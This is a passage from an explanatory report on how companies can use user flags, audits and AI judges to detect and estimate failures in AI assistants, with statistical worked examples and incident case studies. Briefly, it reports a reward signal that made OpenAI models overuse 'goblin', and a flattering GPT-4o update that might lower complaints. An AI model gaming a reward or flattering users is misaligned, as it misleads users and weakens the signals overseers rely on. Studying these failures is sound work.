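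A new user starts with a score of 0.5, and someone with 18 confirmed reports out of 20 has 0.86. If reviewers read only reports from users who score at least 0.6, they will never read a new user's first report, so that user can never earn a higher score. Honest users from a minority group can score even lower than new users. Suppose a speaker of a regional dialect correctly reports ten insulting answers, but the reviewers don't know the dialect and confirm only three. The speaker's score falls to 0.33, and reviewers stop reading reports from one of the few people who could have spotted the problem. In a school where pupils share an account, one pupil's prank reports could cause reviewers to ignore the whole class.

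Reviewers can limit both problems by reading a random sample of low-scoring reports. A company can also keep separate scores for each subject, so that a pupil's mistaken flags about grammar don't count against their report of a threat. Scores should affect the order in which reviewers read reports of serious harm, but reviewers should still read all of them.

Merging duplicate reports of a problem stops one person from filling the queue by pressing a button fifty times. If the company also discards the count, it can no longer tell when many people have met the same fault. Safe2Tell regards its 3,975 duplicate reports as a sign of a healthy reporting culture, because they show that several people spoke up about one concern. Duolingo's software uses the number of matching reports to help decide which ones staff should read first.

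Giving priority to matching reports disadvantages people with unusual problems. In the data that Matias and colleagues studied, 90% of the accounts accused of harassment appeared in only one report. A rule that required two reports before a review would have left those accounts unreviewed. With an AI assistant, the rule would exclude even more reports of real problems, because usually only one person sees each answer. It would also favour organised campaigns, which can easily supply a second report.

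Rate limits restrict how many reports one user can send in a given time. They stop floods from a single account but do little against a campaign that uses hundreds of accounts. They also block reports from unusually diligent users. In the English course that Coyne and colleagues studied, ten students gave a median of 18.5 ratings each, so a limit of ten would have blocked some ratings from at least five of them. A user who writes in a language the assistant handles badly may meet more failures in a day than others do in a month. The company could accept all such reports and limit only how much each user adds to a total, so that one person could report twenty different faults without being counted as twenty people.

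Human reviewers can recognise jokes that software misses, and can take a clumsy report seriously. But the work is slow and can be unpleasant. The Twitter project's reviewers assessed about 30 reports a day and wrote nearly 60,000 words in three weeks, and some people using the form threatened them. No company could review 200,000 reports a day this closely.

Reviewers also make mistakes, especially about groups they don't know well. A reviewer who doesn't know the local slang may miss an insult in an answer and dismiss the report as a prank. A second reviewer with the relevant background should check a sample of the rejected reports. In schools, a teacher may know at once which pupil is joking, but the company should also give pupils a way to report a conversation without the teacher reading it.

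## Detecting a new fault from a rise in flags

User flags are most useful when something suddenly goes wrong. Users don't flag most failures, but that matters less here because the company only has to notice a change. Suppose an assistant gives ten million English answers a day, and an update makes it insert Thai words into 0.1% of them. If users flag only 1.5% of those 10,000 answers, the company still receives 150 complaints about Thai on the first day, when it would normally receive almost none.

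A rise in flags can reveal a fault that nobody predicted. A company's own tests cover the problems its staff thought of, usually on a fixed set of prompts. Users work with their own documents, on old phones, in less common languages and on month-long projects, and they start using an update within minutes of its release.

### From a rise to a cause

To recognise a rise, the company needs to know the normal flag rate for each product, language and model version, because a serious fault in one of them can barely change the overall rate. If Polish makes up 1% of an assistant's traffic and the flag rate for Polish answers triples, the overall rate may rise by only 2%.

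Software can group reports that describe the same problem in different words. A thumbs-down without a comment is harder to group, but the company can still sort it by the model version, the settings and the kind of question.

The next question is whether a rise exceeds normal variation. If users normally flag a share b of answers, N answers should bring about N × b flags. Chance alone would make that count vary with a standard deviation of about

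√(N × b)

as long as users flag independently of one another. In the worked example near the beginning, 100,000 answers brought 79 flags, so the standard deviation is about 9, and a count of 110 would be clearly unusual.

Real counts vary more than the formula predicts, because people use assistants differently at weekends and a single forum post can prompt hundreds of complaints. With ten million answers a day, the formula gives 7,900 flags and a standard deviation of 89, or about 1%. If the count often swings by 10% for ordinary reasons, a company that relied on the formula would raise an alarm most weeks. It should instead measure the variation on comparable past days and allow for the number of counts it watches. With 1,000 combinations of product, language and version, and an alarm at three standard deviations, one or two false alarms a day would occur by chance.

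Engineers then try to reproduce the fault by running the flagged prompts on the old and new versions, several times each, because the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. To find the cause, they compare the time the flags began to rise with a log of recent changes, undo the change most likely to be responsible, and see whether the fault disappears.

### Fifty million messages to WeChat

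Evidence on how well this works at scale comes from ordinary software. *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) analysed all 50,378,766 feedback messages that users sent in one year to six services of the Chinese platform WeChat, including messaging, payments, games and e-books.

The researchers read 10,000 of the messages, chosen at random, and found that 4,450 reported no fault. One user asked for a yawning emoji, and another complained about an unhappy boss. They then trained a classifier on the 10,000 messages and ran it on the whole set. It marked 66.5% of the messages about the main messaging service as reports of faults, but only 10.9% of those about the workplace version.

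The classifier's overall figure for the six services is about 34%, far below the 55.5% in the sample that the researchers read. The classifier was about 90% accurate on test messages, and errors at that rate would have lowered the figure only to a little over half. The exact shares are therefore doubtful, but a company that counted every message would clearly include many that aren't about faults.

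The messaging service makes users pick a category through several menus before they can write anything. Jiang and colleagues think this deters idle messages, which would explain why a high share of the service's reports are real. The menus may deter honest reports too, as the menu in Ofcom's trial seems to have done. A company that changes its reporting form should therefore set a new baseline before looking for a rise in flags.

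The researchers collected 509 tickets from the platform's issue-tracking system to see whether more severe faults draw more user reports. Each ticket described a known fault and listed the user reports about it. The researchers used these descriptions to sort the tickets into five levels of severity. More severe faults generally drew more reports, but one fault at the second-highest level drew only 15, while one at the lowest level drew 10,500. An alarm based only on the number of reports would have missed the first fault or ranked it below trivial ones. All 509 faults had at least one user report, so the study can't show how many severe faults users never reported.

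In most of the services, neither negative language nor a long message reliably indicated a severe fault. The researchers thought users' histories were more promising, because 9 of the 159 people who had sent apparently severe reports about the messaging service had reported another severe fault within the year. That is weak evidence without the same figure for people who reported minor faults.

The topics of the reports changed little from one software version to the next, which supports using past reports as a baseline. But the researchers compared the whole mix of topics, and a new fault behind 15 reports among 10,000 would barely alter it. They also did not test a working alarm, so they did not measure what share of faults one would catch. An earlier system they describe, iFeedback, tracks combinations of words in users' reports to detect faults as they happen. Jiang and colleagues recommend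 combining such reports with automatic measurements of how the service is running.

### Three faults in Claude at once

In August 2025, Claude users began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the model.

| Fault | Began | What users could see | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
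| Some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | Worse answers | From 4 September, complete on 18 September |
| A wrong setting on one type of server | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A software fault that sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 25–26 August | Answers that were good one moment and poor the next | 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

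The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. It began to investigate in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers. Negative reports jumped that day, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

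The worked example shows why a fault in 0.8% of requests is hard to detect from total flags. If half of the misrouted answers become failures, adding 400 failures per 100,000 answers, and users flag them at the usual rate, total flags rise from 79 to 85. An ordinary busy day could explain that increase of about 7%. But among the misrouted answers alone, the flag rate would be about ten times normal. A company could easily spot that if it recorded which servers produced each answer and compared their flag rates. Anthropic had no clear way to link the reports it received to its recent changes.

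The reports also contradicted one another. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. The faults had different symptoms, and together they looked like random decline.

Users also disagreed about the cause. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints about declining Claude Code*, some accused Anthropic of deliberately weakening the model, while others blamed users' overlong conversations or increasingly complex code. Anthropic denies ever lowering quality to cope with demand. The users who complained were right that something had changed, but their theories were poor evidence of the cause.

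Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline that users reported. One reason is that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a faulty system can get full marks on a test that scores only the finished task. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not sent as feedback. A flag therefore gave engineers an example they could examine, as well as adding to the count.

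The reports remained useful after Anthropic found the third fault. Once it had fixed the fault in Haiku 3.5, Anthropic noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, and it fixed that model too. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution.

The first repair came 28 days after the first fault began, and it fixed one of the later faults. Anthropic responded much faster when requests to Claude failed outright. *Elevated errors across many models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an outage on 16 June 2026 in which about 10% of requests to the affected models failed. Anthropic posted its first notice six minutes after the errors began and ended the outage in about two hours. Software can count error messages automatically, but it records a poor answer as a successful request.

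### A second episode in Claude Code

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the systems that serve users, and better tools for investigating user reports. In March 2026, users began complaining again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, identifies three changes as the cause.

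On 4 March, the company shortened the time the model spent reasoning by default, because long delays had made Claude Code appear frozen. Its tests had shown that the change would make answers slightly less capable and waits much shorter. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. The company learned from these reports how users valued a trade-off that its tests had already measured.

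The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Anthropic meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it at every later turn too, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews as well as automated tests. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. The company took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

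On 16 April, the company added an instruction telling the model to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. While investigating the complaints, staff removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic again found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its tests did not initially reproduce the problems. It says that people who used the tool's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online made the repairs possible. Public posts aren't flags, and Anthropic doesn't say how much each source contributed. But both accounts suggest that a few detailed reports can help an engineer more than a sharp rise in thumbs-downs, because the count alone doesn't show what to reproduce.

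### Goblins in ChatGPT

Some faults can't be seen in any single answer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures far too often. One "little goblin" in a metaphor is harmless, so a user has little reason to flag it. The fault was how often the creatures appeared, which the company could see better than any user.

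After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, which led staff to look for verbal tics. OpenAI doesn't describe these early complaints as being about goblins, but a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" several times asked to have them included. The company found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but it did not consider the increases especially alarming.

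Both users and staff noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI broke the figures down by the ChatGPT personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

That pointed to the training, where OpenAI had used a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style. A reward signal is a score that makes some answers more likely and others less likely. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this one tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because later training used some of the model's own answers.

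OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and employees testing it in Codex, the company's programming tool, immediately noticed mentions of goblins again. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. User reports had prompted the first search and contributed to the second, but staff found the cause by counting words across all traffic and examining the training.

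### When flags rise and failures do not

Complaints may rise without a new fault. In August 2024, users complained that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become less helpful. Anthropic replied that it had found no widespread problems and had not changed the model or the system running it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Users had made similar complaints about Claude that April and about ChatGPT in late 2023, according to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*. They may have moved on to harder tasks, or noticed more mistakes once the novelty wore off. But Anthropic could still have missed a fault, since its first checks in 2026 also failed to reproduce faults that turned out to be real.

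Several ordinary events can double the flag rate. The table shows what might happen to the 100,000 answers in the worked example.

| Situation | Failures | True flags | False flags | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 2,000 | 30 | 49 | 0.079% | 38% |
| A redesign makes the thumbs-down easier to reach | 2,000 | 60 | 98 | 0.158% | 38% |
| Users dislike the assistant's new tone | 2,000 | 30 | 128 | 0.158% | 19% |
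| A news story leads users to check answers more closely | 2,000 | 109 | 49 | 0.158% | 69% |
| The model gets worse | 7,450 | 112 | 46 | 0.158% | 71% |

The failure rate stays at 2% in every case except the last, where it has to almost quadruple to double the flag rate. Checking a sample of the flags would help identify the change of tone, because a larger share would be about answers that had nothing wrong with them. Those complaints may still be a good reason to restore the old tone. Checking a sample would not distinguish the news story from the worse model, since the extra flags would be mostly true in both cases.

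To tell whether the model got worse or only users' behaviour changed, reviewers need random samples of answers from before and after the rise, including answers that nobody flagged. In a sample of 500 answers from before the rise, they would expect about 10 failures. In 500 from after it, they would expect about 10 again if only users' behaviour had changed, or about 37 if the model had got worse.

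A new group of users can also raise the flag rate. Suppose established users flag 0.06% of answers and newcomers flag 0.2%. If newcomers grow from a tenth of the traffic to half, the overall rate rises from 0.074% to 0.13%, even though neither group flags more often than before. Comparing each group's flag rate with its own past rate shows that the rise came from the change in users. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common among those that Claude users rated, and a similar change in who rates answers may explain part of that rise.

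A gradual release rules out many of these explanations. If a random 5% of users receive an update first, a news story or the start of a school term affects them and everyone else alike, so a clear difference in flag rates between the two groups on the same day points to the update. The difference may still come from a new button or an unpopular tone if the update included one, so the company should release such changes separately from a new model.

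The flag rate can also stay flat while answers get worse. In an earlier example, failures doubled but became harder to notice, and the number of flags fell from 79 to 78. A fault that pleases users, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update, might reduce complaints. Reviewers should check a random sample of answers after every major update, even if the flag rate has not changed.

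## Estimating the true failure rate from flags

To tell which topic has the most failures, a company needs to know both how many flags each topic gets and how likely users are to flag a failure in it.

Suppose an assistant gives 60,000 answers about coding and 40,000 about medicine, and reviewers have already removed the false flags.

| | Coding | Medical advice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
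| Failure rate | 1% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Failures | 600 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| Share of failures that users flag | 5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| True flags | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Users flag a larger share of the coding failures because faulty code is easier to notice than bad medical advice. Coding gets three times as many flags as medical advice, although medical advice has more than three times as many failures. Dividing by the number of answers doesn't correct the ranking, because coding still gets twice as many flags per answer.

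The number of failures equals the number of true flags divided by the chance that a user flags a failure. If a company receives three times as many true flags for coding as for medical answers, coding has more failures only if users are less than three times as likely to flag a coding failure as a medical one. If they are ten times as likely, medical answers have more failures, but the company can't determine this from the flags alone.

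### Checking 400 answers per topic

Reviewers can get the missing information by auditing a random sample of answers. If they check 400 from each topic, they will find on average 4 failures in coding and 20 in medical advice. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, which means that about 95% of samples would produce a range that contains the true value.

| | Coding | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
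| Failures found in 400 answers | 4 | 20 |
| Estimated failure rate | 1% (0.4% to 2.5%) | 5% (3.3% to 7.6%) |
| Estimated failures in all answers | 600 (230 to 1,530) | 2,000 (1,300 to 3,040) |
| Estimated chance of flagging | 5% (2% to 13%) | 0.5% (0.3% to 0.8%) |

The two failure rates differ clearly enough that checking 800 answers is sufficient to reverse the ranking the flags suggested. The coding estimate is still rough. Reviewers would have to check about 6,100 coding answers to estimate that rate to within a quarter of a percentage point.

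The company estimates the overall failure rate by weighting each topic's rate by its share of the traffic, which gives 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%, with an interval of about 1.6% to 3.6%. Dividing the 24 failures by the 800 answers in the sample would give 3%, which is too high because medical advice makes up half the sample but only 40% of the traffic.

The last row of the table estimates the chance of flagging by dividing all the true flags in a topic by its estimated failures. The company can't estimate this chance from the audit alone, because the expected number of flags among the 20 medical failures in the sample is only about 0.1. The intervals in that row understate the uncertainty because they treat the number of flags as exact, when ten flags could easily have been seven or thirteen by chance.

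Companies have published some error rates measured on ordinary traffic. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% from the older o3 had at least one major incorrect claim. Samples of 400 answers would easily be large enough to detect a difference of that size.

An audit's accuracy depends on how accurate its reviewers are. If they wrongly reject one sound answer in a hundred, the measured failure rate for coding roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. Medical tests make similar errors, and *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) corrects for them using the test's known error rates. A company could estimate its reviewers' error rates by having a panel of specialists recheck some of their decisions.

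Epidemiologists have also worked out how to combine a random sample with voluntary reports. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considers a retirement community where residents can choose to take a test, and those with symptoms are most likely to take it. Staff then test a small random sample of all residents. They count the volunteers' cases directly and use the sample only to estimate the number of cases among residents who did not volunteer. Staff must draw the sample after voluntary testing has closed, so that it can't affect who volunteers, and nearly everyone chosen must agree to take part.

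This design would suit flags, but they would add little to the estimate's precision, nearly all of which would come from the audit. In the simulations by Lyles and colleagues, volunteers accounted for about 55% of all cases. By the paper's formula, that shrinks the margin of error by about a third compared with the random sample alone. When users flag 0.5% of medical failures, the margin shrinks by about a quarter of one percent.

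### Making each flag count for more

Inverse-probability weighting makes each flagged failure stand for similar failures that nobody flagged. If users flag failure i with probability πᵢ, then

estimated failures = Σ 1/πᵢ

where the sum covers the flagged failures. Each coding flag counts as 1/0.05 = 20 failures and each medical flag as 1/0.005 = 200, so the 40 flags give 30 × 20 + 10 × 200 = 2,600 failures.

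That only repeats what the audit found, because the probabilities came from the audit. The method is more useful between audits. If the next month brings 45 coding flags and 10 medical ones, the company can estimate 900 coding failures and 2,000 medical ones without checking any more answers, as long as users are as likely to flag a failure as before. If a redesigned button doubles that chance, the estimate will double even if the number of failures hasn't changed.

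Large weights also magnify random variation. The number of medical flags would typically vary by about three from month to month, and because each flag represents 200 failures, the estimate would vary by about 600.

A bigger problem is that users are more likely to flag some failures within a topic than others. Suppose 400 of the medical failures are obvious and users flag 9 of them, while the other 1,600 are subtle and users flag only 1. The average chance of flagging is 0.5%, as before. If a new model fixes every obvious failure, the company can expect only one flag from the 1,600 that remain, and the weight of 200 turns that flag into an estimate of 200 failures. The company would report a 90% drop in medical failures when the true drop was 20%. Separate weights for obvious and subtle failures would solve this, but an audit would have to find enough of each kind to estimate the weights.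 No weight can correct for failures that users never flag.

Post-stratification divides all the answers into groups and weights each group's failure rate by its share of the traffic:

overall failure rate = Σ (N_c / N) × p_c

N_c is the number of answers in group c, N is the total, and p_c is the estimated failure rate in that group. The audit's 2.6% is an example, with topics as the groups. It is reliable because each p_c came from a random sample.

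Users' ratings are a poor substitute for an audit when estimating p_c. Suppose users also give a thumbs-up to 0.2% of the sound answers, or about 119 in coding and 76 in medical advice. Then 20% of the rated answers in coding and 12% in medical advice have a thumbs-down. Weighting these by traffic gives an overall failure rate of about 17% instead of 2.6%, and coding still looks worse than medical advice. The weights correct the mix of topics, but within each topic users are still more likely to rate a failure than a sound answer. Post-stratification works on ratings only if, within each topic, the chance that a user rates an answer doesn't depend on its quality. This is hardly ever true of flags, because users send them when they think an answer is bad.

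### Comparing flags with a second list

Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. According to Webster and Kemp's *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), the Danish biologist C. G. J. Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord.

Suppose users flag 40 real failures, a separate automated detector finds 500, and 8 appear on both lists. The detector found 8 of the 40 flagged failures, or 20%. If it finds 20% of all failures, its 500 must be a fifth of the total:

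total = 40 × 500 / 8 = 2,500

Users therefore flagged 40 of 2,500 failures, a recall of 1.6%. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to judge how complete their records are. *Hepatitis A surveillance* compares two reporting systems using Chapman's formula, a version designed to reduce bias in small samples:

total = (40 + 1) × (500 + 1) / (8 + 1) − 1 ≈ 2,281

The estimate's 95% interval is wide, from about 1,040 to 3,520, because the estimate rests on eight shared failures. Webster and Kemp calculate that the widely used formulas often give totals that are too small, with substantial errors in some published applications.

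*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* sets out four conditions for the method. Applied to flags, they are:

- Both lists cover the same answers, over the same period, with the same definition of a failure.
- The company can tell when a flag and a detection refer to the same failure.
- Neither list depends on the other. If staff run the detector mainly on flagged conversations, the overlap will be too large and the total too low.
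- Every failure has the same chance as any other of appearing on a given list.

False detections also make the estimate too high. If 200 of the detector's 500 finds are not failures, only 300 should count, and the estimate falls to 1,500.

The fourth condition is the least realistic, because software can often detect the errors that are obvious to users. Suppose there are actually 10,000 failures, 2,000 obvious and 8,000 subtle.

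| | Obvious failures | Subtle failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by users | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Found by the detector | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| On both lists | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The company would see the same counts as before (40, 500 and 8) and again estimate 2,500 failures, a quarter of the true number. Flaggers and the detector fairly often catch the same obvious failures, so the lists look more complete than they are. Undetected hallucinations are especially likely to be missing from both. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) describes this kind of dependence between lists as common in public health and demography, where it makes estimated totals too low.

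The estimated total can also be too high if users and the detector tend to catch different kinds of failure. For example, a detector that only checks citations may find failures that users rarely notice and miss the rude answers that users flag. The two sets will then overlap too little, which inflates the estimate.

The two lists alone cannot show how far they depend on each other. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) calls the independence assumption untestable and describes two ways to weaken it. An analyst can apply the method separately to groups of similar cases, or add more lists and model the dependence between them. Neither helps with failures that no list could catch. A company can also give a range instead of a single number, as *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) recommends. If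 its staff assume that the overlap is between one and four times what independence would produce, the total lies between 2,500 and 10,000, before allowing for chance.

A random audit is a much safer second list, because failures that users flag are no more likely to be drawn than other failures. But with only 0.1 flagged failures expected among the 400 audited medical answers, the overlap between the lists would usually be zero, and the estimate requires dividing by that overlap. The company would do better to estimate the failure rate directly from the audit.

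### A Bayesian correction for sparse ratings

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (May 2026), Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco propose a way to estimate quality from ratings alone. They cite a deployed system where 34% of answers were good according to user feedback, but 83% were good according to a corrected estimate.

Their software first groups conversations by topic. Each topic has n answers, of which an unknown share q are good. Users rate good answers with probability r₊ and bad ones with probability r₋, so the company should expect

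thumbs-up = n × q × r₊

thumbs-down = n × (1 − q) × r₋

The company knows the number of answers, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, which leaves two equations with three unknowns: the share of answers that are good, the share of good answers that users rate, and the share of bad answers that users rate. If 10,000 answers get 100 thumbs-ups and 200 thumbs-downs, perhaps half the answers are good and users rate 2% of the good ones and 4% of the bad. But the counts fit equally well if 90% are good and users rate 1.1% of the good ones and 20% of the bad.

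To estimate quality from ratings, Morandi and Viswanathan make assumptions about how people rate. Their Bayesian model combines these assumptions, called priors, with the data. The model is hierarchical, so its estimates for topics with few ratings also use information from other topics. One prior puts r₊ at around 7%, most plausibly between 4% and 11%. The other assumes users are around 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4.6. The model has no strong prior about quality.

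To test this, they used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with four AI answers each. They counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. The software discarded about half of the 20,000 answers because it couldn't assign them to a clear topic, leaving 10,232 answers in 18 topics. The true share of good answers was 62.5%.

The researchers then simulated biased users. In each topic, users rated between 2% and 12% of good answers, and were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad one.

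| Method | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 62.5% | – |
| Raw share of thumbs-ups | 26.2% | – |
| Weighting by each topic's rating rate | 37.9% | – |
| Bayesian model that ignores users' readiness to rate bad answers | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| Bayesian model with priors about rating behaviour | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

In 50 repeats of the simulation, each with new random rating behaviour, the model with the priors produced an interval containing the true value every time. The model that ignored the bias never did, which is a useful warning because its intervals were narrow and looked convincing.

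The perfect score is largely due to the width of the successful intervals, typically about 40 percentage points. Reviewers could get an interval of that width by checking about two dozen randomly drawn answers, or one less than 10 points wide by checking 400.

The priors also suited the simulation. The 7% in the first prior is the midpoint of the 2% to 12% range from which the simulator drew its rating rates. When the researchers removed the bias against bad answers, the raw ratings were off by only 2.5 points, and the correction raised the error to 12.5 points. When users were up to 30 times as likely to rate a bad answer, the correction cut the error from 43 points to about 13.

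For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the numbers of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, assuming that half the answers are good. They argue that this assumption does little harm if the true share is between 30% and 70%, which they consider a generous range for a commercial product. Yet the deployed system they cite was at 83%. In the two-topic example, 97.4% of answers are good, and users give 195 thumbs-ups and 40 thumbs-downs. The company would therefore assume that users are a fifth as likely to rate a bad answer as to rate a good one, when they are actually about eight times as likely. The resulting prior would give almost no probability to the true ratio.

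All 50 trials used the same answers and the same true quality, so they did not test the method on a very good or very bad assistant. The simulated users never misjudged an answer, pressed the wrong icon or joked, and they rated 16.7% of all answers, while users of the real products the paper describes rate 0.5% to 5%. A simulation also cannot show whether real users within a topic rate answers for reasons the model leaves out. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the estimate against a small set of answers that people have judged, so the company would still need an audit.

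### Whether an AI judge can do the audit

An AI model can check millions of answers at far lower cost than human reviewers, but how well it recognises bad ones depends partly on what counts as bad.

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from conversations with a Chinese AI assistant, uses users' reactions to label answers as good or bad. Negative reactions include disliking the answer, complaining, repeating or rephrasing the question, and moving on too quickly to have read the answer. Dislikes were by far the rarest, with 65 in 40,000 conversations, compared with 10,337 repeated questions. When the researchers had an AI model label what had gone wrong in 1,000 bad cases, 34.3% were too wordy or repetitive, 24.8% left the task incomplete and only 11.0% contained a factual error. The benchmark therefore measures whether a judge can predict dissatisfaction, and an answer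 with a false claim can count as good if the claim pleases the user.

Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to sort 1,000 good and 1,000 bad cases, and all 26 under-detected the bad ones. They also trained a judge on about 17,000 answers with real user ratings. The last column of the table is calculated for the two-topic example, assuming each judge would make errors at the same rates there.

| Judge | Good cases recognised | Bad cases recognised | Overall accuracy | Failure rate it would report if the truth were 2.6% |
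|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (best overall of the 26) | 89.1% | 61.5% | 75.3% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (best of the 26 on bad cases) | 85.0% | 65.1% | 75.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 (worst on bad cases) | 99.7% | 11.6% | 55.6% | 0.6% |
| Judge trained on user ratings | 82.1% | 72.4% | 77.2% | 19.3% |

Most of these judges would greatly overstate the failure rate, even though they miss many failures. Sound answers are so common that wrongly rejecting even a tenth of them adds more to the estimate than the missed failures subtract. The judge that is most accurate on the benchmark, where half the cases are bad, would give the worst estimate on traffic with few bad cases.

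Three experienced customer-service workers also found the task hard. Each judged 50 cases, and they were right 66% to 74% of the time and recognised 72% to 76% of the bad ones. Some of the models' errors may reflect how unpredictable users are. Newer models may do better than these 26.

Hong and colleagues used the trained judge to score new answers to 4,900 questions where the original answer had drawn negative feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 57.1% of its answers judged good. When models had to respond to a user's complaint, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with only 12.8%. These scores are a model's predictions of what users would like, on questions chosen for their difficulty, so they are weak evidence of ordinary failure rates. They also depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.2 judged 78.3% of its own answers good and gave no model from another company more than 54.3%, while the trained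 judge ranked GPT-5.2 second from last.

A company can correct a judge's estimate if it knows how often the judge errs. The correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply comes from medical testing. With a as the share of failures the judge catches and b as the share of sound answers it passes,

failure rate = (share judged bad + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

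For Claude Opus 4.7 in the example, this gives (0.122 + 0.891 − 1) / (0.615 + 0.891 − 1), or about 2.6%. But the company has to estimate a and b from answers that people have checked, and small errors in them can change the result substantially. If the judge really passes 88% of sound answers and the company believes it passes 89.1%, the corrected estimate is 4.7% instead of 2.6%.

Reviewers might therefore do better to estimate the failure rate directly. Lee and colleagues compare the two uses of a fixed number of human checks, assuming that the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers and can check unlimited traffic. When half of all answers are failures, the judge must be right about 85% of the time to beat an audit by people alone. When 2.6% are failures, it must be right about 97.6% of the time, according to their formula. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users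 vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat the human audit. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The company also needs a new human-checked sample each time it changes the assistant, because the old correction may no longer hold. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. The judge Mistral Large had an a + b − 1 of 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's, where 0 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect judge. Applying one correction to both models can reverse their ranking, and in one comparison it confidently favoured the less accurate model.

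Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. By the paper's measure, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Combining different types of AI judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and another type of judge also tend to be wrong in the same places. A company that used two AI judges as its lists for capture–recapture would probably greatly underestimate the total.

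AI judges can still help an audit find more failures with the same number of reviews. In the example, Claude Opus 4.7 would mark about 12,200 of the 100,000 answers as bad, and 13% of those would be real failures, compared with 1.1% of the rest. If reviewers check 400 random answers from each group, they should find about 57 failures, compared with 21 in a simple random sample of 800. Weighting each group's failure rate by the group's actual size keeps the overall estimate unbiased even though the judge is often wrong, because people check both groups and the company sets each answer's chance of being selected.

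## Retraining an assistant on user flags

A company that misreads its user flags gets a wrong estimate of its model's failures. If it also trains the model on those flags, the same errors affect the answers everyone gets, including the many users who never rate anything.

### From a thumbs-up to a reward signal

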